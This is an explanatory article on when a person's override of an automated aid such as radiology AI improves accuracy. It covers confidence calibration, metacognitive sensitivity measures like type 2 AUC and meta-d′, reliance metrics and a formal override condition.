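# When Overriding an Automated Aid Helps: Self-Confidence and Knowing When One Is Right

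## Accepting or overriding an automated aid: the basic choice

An automated aid is a machine that acts or makes recommendations while a person keeps the power to overrule it. Examples include an airliner's autopilot, the controller that sets a pump in a chemical plant, and an AI model that marks suspicious spots on X-rays. A person overrides the aid by following their own judgment when the two disagree. Hospitals, courts and airlines give people this power largely because they expect them to catch the machine's mistakes, but skill alone does not guarantee that they will. A person who overrules the aid in the wrong cases gets worse results than the aid would have produced alone, so the results depend heavily on whether people can tell, when they disagree with the aid, that they are right. Psychologists study this by asking whether people are more confident when they are right than when they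 are wrong.

A radiologist checks a chest scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The software has flagged a clot, but the radiologist sees none and has to sign a report that gives a single answer. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied this choice across more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced such a tool. The radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. At first they rejected 30% of the flagged clots, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the tool was good, or they may have stopped catching its errors. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure who was right.

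### Only disagreements count

Being able to override an aid affects the final answer only when the person and the aid disagree. If the radiologist and the software agree, the report gives the same answer whichever one the radiologist believes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid's recommendation, given that it differs from their own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, apply the same restriction because of a measurement problem. If a person gives an answer, the aid confirms it and the person gives it again, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgment.

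Agreement can still be dangerous, because the person and the aid may both be wrong. If a radiologist and the software both miss a clot, they have no disagreement to resolve, and the patient goes home untreated. An override can correct only errors that the two do not share, so the value of keeping a person in charge depends on how much the person's mistakes differ from the machine's. If the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, but with more possible answers both can be wrong. For example, a dermatologist and an aid may name two different skin diseases while the patient has a third.

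### The four outcomes

Person and aid can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. For a yes-or-no question they work out as follows.

| Person's own judgment | Aid's answer | Person keeps own judgment | Person follows the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No disagreement; final answer right | No disagreement; final answer right |
| Right | Wrong | Beneficial override; final answer right | Over-reliance; final answer wrong |
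| Wrong | Right | Harmful override (under-reliance); final answer wrong | Correct use of the aid; final answer right |
| Wrong | Wrong | No disagreement; final answer wrong | No disagreement; final answer wrong |

An override is beneficial when it replaces the aid's wrong answer with a right one, and harmful when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In a single yes-or-no case, a harmful override is therefore the same as an instance of under-reliance.

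Radiologists can rely too much on an automated aid when screening mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports on a test with 60 mammograms, 14 of which showed cancers that the aid had missed. On such cases, radiologists who worked without the aid had a detection rate 32 percent higher than those who used it. Presumably some who would have found the cancer on their own accepted the aid's false all-clear, although average rates don't show which individual judgments changed.

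The names vary between studies. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write of correct and wrong overriding, while Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use corrective and detrimental. Studies also differ, more importantly, on the last row of the table. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten count over-reliance whenever the final answer matches a wrong aid, even if the person already held the same wrong answer. About ten others follow Schemmer and colleagues and count only cases in which the person and the aid initially disagreed. The narrower count is better for studying overrides, because software that misses a clot does not mislead a radiologist who would have missed it anyway.

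### Why average accuracy does not settle the single case

Some automation researchers have recommended always following an aid that is right more often than the person using it. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2008 paper that gives the example of an aid that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 50% of the time. The person has little to add when the gap is that wide, but most gaps are narrower.

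Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, offered Knowable Magazine a hypothetical case in which a tool detects 95% of the nodules on chest scans and radiologists detect 90%. A radiologist will still find some nodules that the tool misses, because people and machines read images differently. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool misses 50. If its misses are independent of the radiologist's, the radiologist catches 45 of those 50 but misses 95 that the tool found. Siding with the tool in every disagreement yields 950 nodules, siding with the radiologist yields 900, and picking the right side each time yields 995. Reporting everything that either of them finds would also yield 995, but it would include every false alarm from both, so someone has to judge the disagreements.

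One way for a weaker judge to pick the right side in a disagreement is to know which of their own readings are reliable. Suppose a radiologist and an aid each read 100 yes-or-no cases. The aid is right 80% of the time, and its errors fall at random. The radiologist is right in 90% of the 50 clear cases and 50% of the 50 murky ones, or 70% overall. In the clear cases the two will typically disagree 13 times, with the radiologist right in nine and the aid in four. In the murky cases they will typically disagree 25 times, with the radiologist right in five and the aid in 20. With the same skill and the same aid, the radiologist would get 70 answers right by overriding in every disagreement, 80 by never overriding, 65 by overriding only in the murky cases, and 85 by overriding only in the clear ones, which is more than either achieves alone.

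This example is hard to reconcile with an argument that Schemmer and colleagues take from earlier work on automation. They distinguish an aid's systematic errors, which people may learn to recognize, from its random errors, which have no pattern. If all its errors were random, they argue, people should always follow an aid that performs better than they do on average and never follow one that performs worse. But in the 100 cases the aid's errors are entirely random, and selective overriding still helps because the radiologist's own errors have a pattern. People can therefore improve on an aid by recognizing either its weak points or their own.

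Mishra and colleagues point out that a person who receives the same kind of output every time has no basis for following the aid in one case and overriding it in another. In their experiment, 240 participants judged used-car prices with an aid that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. Visible agreement made people follow the aid more, although the aid was right 75% of the time with or without it. A cue that varies from case to case, including a person's own feeling of confidence, helps with the choice only if it varies with whether the aid or the person is right.

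How often a person overrides an aid is separate from which cases the person overrides. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with an example in which the aid is right in seven of ten cases and a person overrides it in three. If those three are the aid's errors, all ten final answers are right. If one override replaces a right answer instead, eight are right, and if all three do, only four are. Choosing the three cases at random would give an average of 5.8 right answers, compared with seven for the aid alone.

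Confusing how often people follow an aid with how well they choose when to follow it has produced contradictory diagnoses. Guo and colleagues describe a common result in which people with an aid do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone. This suggests that people follow the aid too seldom, but when researchers examine individual cases, they trace most of the loss to wrong recommendations that people accepted, which is over-reliance. Guo and colleagues propose comparing each person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the aid equally often but chooses the best cases in which to follow it. They call the gap between the two discrimination loss. Reliance loss is what even this ideal decision-maker loses by following the aid too often or too seldom.

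### Trust, self-confidence and confidence in one case

Research on automation has long treated trust as central to whether a person follows an aid or overrides it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is observable behavior, and it often doesn't match trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and a client may distrust a bank advisor but still conclude that the advice is the best option available. When trust does govern behavior, both too much and too little of it cause harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and paper-mill operators who lost much of the benefit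 of automated controllers by rejecting them.

Trust is a judgment about the machine, while self-confidence is the probability, stated or felt, that one's own judgment or manual control is right. According to Lee and See, operators tend to choose manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust in the system is low, and automatic control when the reverse is true. People who trust an aid equally may therefore treat it quite differently. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though the researchers had modeled it on the participants' own behavior so that it performed exactly as well as they did.

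Self-confidence can be about a whole task or a single case. A radiologist may feel highly competent at finding clots but quite unsure about the scan on the screen. Confidence in the whole task may be a reasonable guide to whether one should run a pump by hand for the next hour. But it is the same in every disagreement with the aid, so it cannot show in which ones to override.

*Confidence bias* is the gap between how confident people are in their individual answers, on average, and how often they are right. A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative one is underconfidence. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose radiologists A and B are both right on 80% of scans. A is always 95% confident, while B is 99% confident when right and 90% confident when wrong. Both are overconfident, B slightly more so, but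 B's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If B always overrode the aid at 99% confidence and deferred to it at 90%, none of B's overrides would be harmful. A can't use such a rule because A's confidence never varies. Lowering it to 80% would make it accurate on average but still wouldn't help A decide which disagreements to contest.

Either fault can lead to harmful overrides, so a record of harmful overrides is not enough to identify which fault caused them. An agent can also have high sensitivity without high accuracy. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* derives conditions under which a less accurate agent with higher sensitivity makes a joint decision more accurate.

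### How experimenters set up the choice

In some experiments, participants run a process and can switch between manual and automatic control. Lee and See describe one in which participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand the pump over to an automatic controller. Such simulations are called microworlds, simplified versions of a real system that keep its essential elements. Each choice covers a stretch of time, so these experiments suit questions about trust and about self-confidence for a whole task. The choices are hard to sort into the four outcomes, because while the operator runs the pump by hand, nobody, including the operator, sees what the controller would have done. People who mistrust a controller leave it off and so have little chance to notice that it has improved, which may be one reason trust does not fully recover when reliability does.

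The judge-advisor procedure comes from research on how people take advice from one another. A participant, the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer and then gives a final answer. In the experiments discussed here, the advisor is a machine. Because the participant answers before seeing the advice, the experimenter can place every disagreement in the table of outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence, or a longer version of it, in 20 of their 22 studies. Some researchers record only how often people switch to the aid's answer or, for numerical estimates, how far they move toward it (the "weight of advice"). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that such measures describe what people do, and that it is harder to determine whether they were right to do it.

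In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, some 200 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the aid's verdict and could revise both answer and rating. The researchers chose reviews on which the aid was right exactly half the time. Among participants who saw only the verdict, those who had been wrong switched to right advice in 30% of cases, and those who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice in 72%. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. The figures together suggest that they could barely do so, because participants also kept their wrong answers 70% of the time when the advice was right. A group that also saw which words had influenced the verdict did somewhat better, keeping 69% of its right answers and 61% of its wrong ones.

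Schoeffer and colleagues object to this procedure because many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and because people may anchor on the one the experiment made them give. They favor a concurrent arrangement, in which the case and the advice appear together. But then the experimenter never learns what the person would have answered alone, or how sure they would have been, which is a serious drawback for studying self-confidence.

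Other experiments let people hand over whole cases. In *Knowing (not) to know*, experts worked through a series of prediction tasks and could delegate each one to an AI. A person who delegates this way decides case by case, as a judge with an advisor does, but usually without seeing the machine's answer. Because they can't see whether the aid disagrees with them, they have to decide based on how sure they feel about the case and what they believe about the aid in general. In some delegated cases the person and the aid would have agreed, so delegating makes no difference to accuracy.

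## Measuring whether confidence tracks correctness

To find out whether people's confidence could guide their overrides, researchers record whether each of a person's own answers was right and how confident the person was in it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain why one overall self-rating cannot replace this record. If people rate their memory from 1 to 10 and then do worse on a test than they predicted, they may have been reluctant to admit a weakness (bias) or unable to tell which of their memories were wrong (sensitivity). A single rating cannot separate the two. The same limit applies when an operator gives one rating of self-confidence for a whole task.

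### Bias and calibration

Researchers can compute confidence bias, which is average confidence minus accuracy, only if people state their confidence as a probability. They can't subtract accuracy from a rating of 4 on a seven-point scale, because the rating doesn't correspond to a specific probability of being correct.

Bias is average confidence minus average accuracy, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose someone is 100% confident in half of their answers and 40% confident in the other half, and is right 70% of the time in each. Their bias is zero, even though they are overconfident by 30 points in one half and underconfident by 30 points in the other. Calibration is stricter because it requires confidence and accuracy to match at each level of confidence. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence.

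The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far someone falls short of this. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The person in the last example has an ECE of 0.30. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure for human self-confidence. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence and is best read together with the bias.

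The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Fleming and Lau show how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

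- Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). It depends only on how often the person is right.
- Calibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Despite its name, a high value is bad.
- Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between accuracy at each confidence level and overall accuracy. It is high when some levels contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones.

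The total therefore mixes skill, calibration and sensitivity, and a poor score could come from any of them.

Fleming and Lau illustrate the difference between calibration and resolution with a person who is right 60% of the time and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. They describe her calibration as poor and her resolution as good. Under their formula, her resolution is already at its maximum, because resolution depends on how right and wrong answers are distributed across the confidence levels, not on the levels' numerical values. Moving her ratings to 100% and 0% would therefore improve only her calibration, although Fleming and Lau say that more widely spaced ratings would improve her resolution.

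### Sensitivity

Measures of sensitivity use only the order of the confidence ratings, so they also work with a seven-point scale. In the simplest case, people report high or low confidence. The *type 2 hit rate* is the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the *type 2 false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. ("Type 1" refers to the original task, such as finding a clot, and "type 2" to judging one's own answer.) Confidence is informative if the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate.

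A scale with more levels allows several cuts between "high" and "low", and each cut gives a pair of rates. Plotting hit rates against false-alarm rates produces the type 2 ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar research). The area under it is the type 2 AUC. As Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put it, this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It can be computed by comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

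Type 2 AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has more confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

If confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, the AUC equals Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the curves' centers in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A distance of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76. Li and Steyvers warn against confusing this AUC with the one usually reported for AI models, which measures how well a model separates, say, scans with clots from scans without them.

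The gamma correlation, long popular in memory research, uses the same pairs but leaves out the ties:

Gamma = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (pairs in the right order + pairs in the wrong order)

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as chance. Dropping the ties can flatter people who use only a few levels of confidence.

### A worked example

Ann and Ben each judge 100 cases and get 70 right. Ann says she is 70% confident every time. Ben says 95% whenever he is right and 85% whenever he is wrong.

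Ann's confidence equals her accuracy, so her bias and her ECE are both zero. Her 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 right-wrong pairs, all tied in confidence, so her AUC is 0.5. Ben's average confidence is 92%, so he is overconfident by 22 points. His 70 answers at 95% are all right, a gap of 5 points, and his 30 answers at 85% are all wrong, a gap of 85 points. His ECE is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.29. But his AUC is 1, because he is more confident in the right answer in all 2,100 pairs.

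The last column of the table is for the radiologist from the earlier example, who was right on 90% of 50 clear scans and 50% of 50 murky ones. We assume the radiologist stated 90% confidence on each clear scan and 50% on each murky one.

| Measure | Ann | Ben | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 92% | 70% |
| Confidence bias | 0 | +22 points | 0 |
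| ECE | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.219 | 0.170 |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.219 | 0 |
| Resolution part | 0 | 0.210 | 0.040 |
| Type 2 AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Gamma | undefined | 1 | 0.8 |

Ann has a perfect score on expected calibration error (ECE) and Ben has a poor one. Her Brier score is also slightly better than his. But only Ben could identify his own errors and defer to an aid on exactly those cases.

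Ben's poor calibration is also easier to fix. Anyone who had seen his record could read his "95%" as "right" and his "85%" as "wrong", which would reduce his ECE to zero. Similarly, Li and Steyvers note that adjusting an AI model's stated confidence afterwards can often fix its calibration, while improving its sensitivity usually requires a different model or different training.

Ben's ECE also depends on the width of the bins. With bins 20 points wide, all his answers fall in the 80% to 100% bin, and his ECE drops from 0.29 to 0.22 even though his ratings are the same.

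Ben is an artificial case, since a person who could tell their right answers from their wrong ones that well on a yes-or-no question would presumably change the wrong ones. The radiologist is more realistic, with good calibration and an AUC well short of 1. Signal detection theory addresses how high the AUC could go for someone who is right 70% of the time.

### From signal detection theory to meta-d′

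Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people distinguish a signal from noise. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) used it in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* to build a measure called meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"). They considered existing measures inadequate because these also reflected people's skill at the task and their preference for one answer over the other. Their later chapter, *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (2014), sets out the mathematics in full.

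The theory starts with the original task. Each scan leaves the radiologist with an impression of some strength, which the theory treats as a single number. Scans with a clot produce stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so the bell curves for the two kinds of scan overlap. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′, and it measures how well the radiologist can tell the two kinds apart. The radiologist reports a clot whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, the criterion *c*. Both numbers follow from the share of clots the radiologist catches (the hit rate) and the share of healthy scans on which they report one (the false-alarm rate):

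d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A radiologist who catches 84% of clots and raises a false alarm on 16% of healthy scans has z values of about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2 and *c* is 0.

The radiologist feels surer the further an impression lies from the criterion. Two more thresholds, one on each side of the criterion, separate low confidence from high. In an example from the 2014 chapter, d′ is 2 and these thresholds lie one standard deviation from the criterion. Half of clot scans then exceed the upper threshold and 84% exceed the criterion, so the radiologist has high confidence in 0.50/0.84, or 59%, of the correct clot reports. Among healthy scans, 2.3% exceed the upper threshold and 16% exceed the criterion, so the radiologist has high confidence in 14%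 of the false clot reports.

Shifting the confidence thresholds while d′ and *c* stay fixed traces out the whole type 2 ROC curve. A person's skill at the task therefore limits how well their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. If the criterion lies midway between the two distributions, the highest possible AUC is about 0.80 for someone who is right 84% of the time and 0.67 for someone who is right 70% of the time. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing because, as Fleming and Lau point out, their right answers are luck and nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones. These limits hold when all cases are equally hard and confidence is based on the same impression as the answer. The radiologist in the table exceeds 0.67 because the scans vary in difficulty and the radiologist can tell which ones are hard.

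Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. Researchers take a person's confidence ratings and estimate the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce them. A computer program tries different values, calculates how often each level of confidence should accompany right and wrong answers, and keeps the values that make the observed ratings most likely. It holds *c*/d′ at the person's actual value so that the ideal observer favors one answer over the other to a similar degree.

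Maniscalco and Lau tested the method on ten million simulated trials. The simulated observer had a d′ of 2 but based its confidence on a noisier copy of the impression behind its answer. The program returned a meta-d′ of 1.07. Dividing this by d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

Here the ratio is about 0.54. Fleming and Lau call it *metacognitive efficiency*. A value of 1 means the person's confidence is as informative as their skill allows, and Fleming and Lau interpret 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the available evidence. Some researchers subtract instead of dividing, which gives a measure called M-diff. Meta-d′ cannot be used to tell why confidence falls short, because different causes can produce the same value.

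Suppose two observers both have a meta-d′ of 1, but one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2. Their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5, although Maniscalco and Lau note that their confidence separates right from wrong answers equally well. This absolute sensitivity, measured by meta-d′, is what matters for someone deciding whether to override an aid. A novice with an M-ratio of 1 makes full use of the evidence they have, but may have so little that they have almost no idea which answers to defend. The M-ratio is more useful for comparing how well people of equal skill know their own errors.

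### How reliable the measures are

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures of sensitivity and efficiency on six existing datasets from two-choice perceptual tasks. To check the measures' validity, Rahnev altered a few confidence ratings, lowering them by a point for right answers and raising them by a point for wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. Altering 6% of the ratings in one dataset reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72.

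The measures did less well on independence from task difficulty. Rahnev found that from the hardest to the easiest versions of the same tasks, the type 2 AUC rose by 2.3 standard deviations, meta-d′ by 2.5 and gamma by 3.0, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.2. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) analyzed data from 6,912 people and also found that the M-ratio declined slightly as performance improved, and that M-diff declined more steeply. AUCs from easy and hard tasks are therefore not comparable, and a group that looks more self-aware may just be more skilled at the task.

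Mixing easy and hard cases also inflates the scores, so Rahnev advises researchers to use a single level of difficulty where they can. The radiologist in the table has an AUC of 0.5 among the clear scans alone, because confidence never varies within that group, and the same is true of the murky scans. The overall AUC of 0.74 comes entirely from telling the two groups apart. This is a distortion for a psychologist who wants to isolate a mental ability. But real work mixes easy and hard cases, and knowing which were which helped the radiologist override selectively.

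Measures of sensitivity depend partly on how confident people are overall, which makes it harder to separate overconfidence from poor sensitivity. Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them look more or less confident overall, and the more confident version had a higher type 2 AUC, by half a standard deviation. Meta-d′ rose by 0.4 and the M-ratio by 0.3, while gamma fell by 0.6. Fleming and Lau recommend the AUC over gamma because, in theory, a general tendency to feel sure does not affect it. Rahnev could not determine why it did. The extreme case is easy to understand, though, since a person who always chooses the top rating has an AUC of 0.5 no matter how much they privately know. An experiment that makes people less confident may therefore shift their measured sensitivity slightly without changing what they know about their errors.

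All these measures also need many answers from each person. Rahnev computed each score separately from the odd and even trials, and the average correlation between the two was 0.42 with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. Guggenmos is more pessimistic and concludes that studies in this field commonly use too few trials. Rahnev attributes the difference to studies that mix several conditions. The M-ratio is especially erratic when d′ is small, because dividing by a number near zero produces extreme values. Guggenmos found that in studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 4% of M-ratios were negative and another 10% were above 1.5. *HMeta-d* (2017) describes a method that estimates a whole group at once, which pulls extreme individual scores toward the group's average, but in Guggenmos's data the method made the dependence on skill stronger.

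Even a precise score may be a poor measure of the person. Rahnev checked whether people's scores held from one day to another in the one dataset that covered several days of testing, with 70 participants. Agreement between days, where 1 is perfect, was 0.16 for the M-ratio with 50 trials and only 0.42 with 400. The older measures, including the AUC, were more stable, but perhaps only because skill at the task is stable. For average confidence, agreement was above 0.86 regardless of the number of trials. A person's general level of confidence is thus much easier to measure reliably than how well that confidence tracks their errors.

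Such unreliability makes real correlations look weaker. By a standard formula, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If people's true M-ratio had a correlation of 0.5 with how much they gain from an aid, a study with 50 trials per person would be expected to find about 0.2, even if it measured the gain perfectly. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions and ideally 400 for comparing people. Schemmer and colleagues' participants judged 16 hotel reviews each, which is enough to compare group averages but too few to rank individuals by sensitivity.

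Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default, because none of the other 16 measures clearly outperformed it, and advises researchers to report several measures together. Most of these measures apply only to questions with two possible answers. The type 2 AUC and gamma require only that each answer be right or wrong, so they can also be used for a dermatologist choosing among many diagnoses.

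### Scoring reliance

People whose confidence tracks their correctness may still not act on it when an aid disagrees, so experimenters also score the final choices. The table lists the main measures for yes-or-no questions and how many of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used each one.

| Measure | How to compute it | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ initial disagreements in which the person was right | 9 |
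| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ initial disagreements in which the aid was right | 10 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers ÷ all initial disagreements | 5 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the aid's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the aid's ÷ all answers | 8 |

For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|. A person who first says 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3.

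The radiologist in the earlier example disagreed with the aid in 38 cases and was right in 14 of them. By overriding only on clear scans, the radiologist kept nine of those 14 right answers and accepted the aid's answer in 20 of the 24 cases where the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is therefore 64%, relative AI reliance 83%, and accuracy with initial disagreement 29 out of 38, or 76%. Because this accuracy depends on how good the aid is, it needs to be compared with the 63% that the radiologist would have scored by always accepting the aid's answer.

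Adding relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance gives a quick test of whether people chose their overrides well. A person who keeps their own answer in a random 72% of disagreements will, on average, keep 72% of their right answers and give up 28% of their wrong ones, for a total of 100%. The radiologist's total is 147%. Schemmer and colleagues' participants kept 72% of their right answers and gave up 30% of their wrong ones, for a total of 102%. The excess over 100% equals the type 2 hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, with "kept the answer" in place of "felt highly confident". Comparing this difference with the one based on confidence, in the same disagreements, can show whether people knew more about their errors than they used.

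Studies that ignore people's first answers compute over-reliance as the share of wrong-advice cases in which the final answer is also wrong, and under-reliance as the share of right-advice cases in which the final answer is wrong. Both rates partly measure how good people are without the aid. If people ignore the aid and their errors are independent of its errors, both rates equal their own error rate. A novice who is right 60% of the time would have a rate of 40% on both measures, and so would appear to over-rely on an aid they ignored, while an expert who is right 90% of the time would have a rate of 10% on both.

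If people never abandon an answer that the aid has confirmed, the two rates break down as follows:

Over-reliance = *e* + (1 − *e*) × (share of right first answers given up for wrong advice)

Under-reliance = *e* × (share of wrong first answers kept against right advice)

Here *e* is the share of first answers that were wrong. In the first formula it is calculated over cases with wrong advice, and in the second over cases with right advice. Training that improved people's own skill would lower both rates even if they treated the aid as before. Only the shares in parentheses describe how people respond to disagreement, and calculating them requires knowing the first answer.

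Concurrent experiments don't collect a first answer. However, a separate group working without the aid can provide an average value for *e*, which researchers can use to estimate how many answers the advice changed, but not which ones.

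## Theory: when selective overriding improves accuracy

How much a person can improve on an aid's accuracy by overriding it depends on how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and on how often they are right when they and the aid disagree. If the aid is much more accurate than the person, most disagreements are the person's mistakes, and overriding helps only if their confidence is a very good guide to when they are right.

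### The override condition

Take a question with two possible answers, where every wrong final answer costs the same. In any disagreement, exactly one side is right. Let *H* be the share of disagreements in which the person overrides, counting only those where the person is right. Let *F* be the same share among those where the person is wrong. (*H* is the measure that the last section called relative self-reliance, and *F* is 1 minus relative AI reliance.) Overrides of the first kind are beneficial and the others are harmful, so:

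Final accuracy = aid's accuracy + *H* × (share of cases in which only the person is right) − *F* × (share of cases in which only the aid is right)

The person improves on the aid if beneficial overrides outnumber harmful ones, which gives the condition:

*H* ÷ *F* > disagreements in which the aid is right ÷ disagreements in which the person is right

Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only the person is right in 70 (0.7 × 0.1) and only the aid is right in 270 (0.3 × 0.9). For overriding to improve on the aid's accuracy, the person must be more than about 3.9 times (270/70) as likely to override in the first group as in the second. Always following the aid gives 900 right answers, always overriding gives 700, and choosing correctly whenever only one of them is right gives 970.

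If errors are independent, the condition implies that overriding the aid in a single case helps only when the person's own probability of being right is higher than the aid's accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1 in their favor. Disagreement from an aid that is right 90% of the time is evidence of 9 to 1 against them, which leaves them with even odds of being right.

The radiologist from the earlier examples is right on 90% of clear scans and 50% of murky ones. With an aid that was right 80% of the time, overriding only on clear scans raised accuracy from 80% to 85%. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the same policy produces 45 beneficial and 45 harmful overrides in 1,000 scans. The gain disappears because the aid is now as accurate as the radiologist is on clear scans, even though the radiologist's skill and self-awareness have not changed.

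If the two kinds of error are not equally harmful, the required ratio changes in proportion. For example, if a harmful override does twice as much harm as a beneficial one prevents, *H* ÷ *F* must exceed 7.7 instead of 3.9.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines a weaker condition called human correction. It holds if, when the person and the AI disagree, the final decision follows the person more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. On a two-choice question, this only requires *H* to be greater than *F*. Anyone who overrides at random fails this test, but passing it does not guarantee an improvement. A person who overrides in 60% of the disagreements they are right about and 30% of the others passes, but would lower accuracy from the aid's 90% to 86.1%.

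A second opinion can fail for the same reason. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes an arrangement in which a second person, judging independently, breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. If the second person is also right 70% of the time, they side with the first in 70% of the disagreements where the first is right and in 30% of those where the first is wrong. *H* ÷ *F* is therefore only 2.3, and accuracy with the aid that is right 90% of the time is 86.8%. For two people of this skill, the arrangement beats the aid alone only if the aid is right less than about 84% of the time.

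### How much sensitivity is worth

To see how the possible gain grows with sensitivity, return to the last section's two bell curves of confidence, for right and wrong answers, and call the distance *d* between their centers the separation. The person overrides whenever their confidence exceeds a threshold. The best threshold lies where an override is as likely to help as to harm. Measured in standard deviations above the average confidence for wrong answers, it is:

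Best threshold = *d*/2 + ln(27/7)/*d*

The table applies this to 1,000 cases with the same aid and person as before.

| Separation | Type 2 AUC | Share of disagreements overridden | Beneficial overrides | Harmful overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | None | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 7% | 14 | 9 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 17% | 44 | 13 | 93.1% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 20% | 60 | 7 | 95.3% |

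With a separation of 0, confidence is useless and the best policy is never to override the aid. A separation of 1 is fairly good for a psychology experiment, but it adds only half a percentage point to accuracy, and only if the person defers to the aid in 93% of disagreements.

Measured values suggest that many people would gain even less. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found average AUCs between 0.70 and 0.75 in three conditions of an experiment on learning with AI assistants. Under the bell-curve assumption, these would add between 0.1 and 0.4 points to the accuracy of the 90% aid. The individual scores are rough, since they come from a six-item test and exclude everyone who got all the items right or all of them wrong. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports much lower sensitivity among people who made judgments with guidance, with an average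 meta-d′ of 0.09 for human guidance and 0.13 for AI guidance. With sensitivity that low, confidence could support almost no useful overrides of a good aid.

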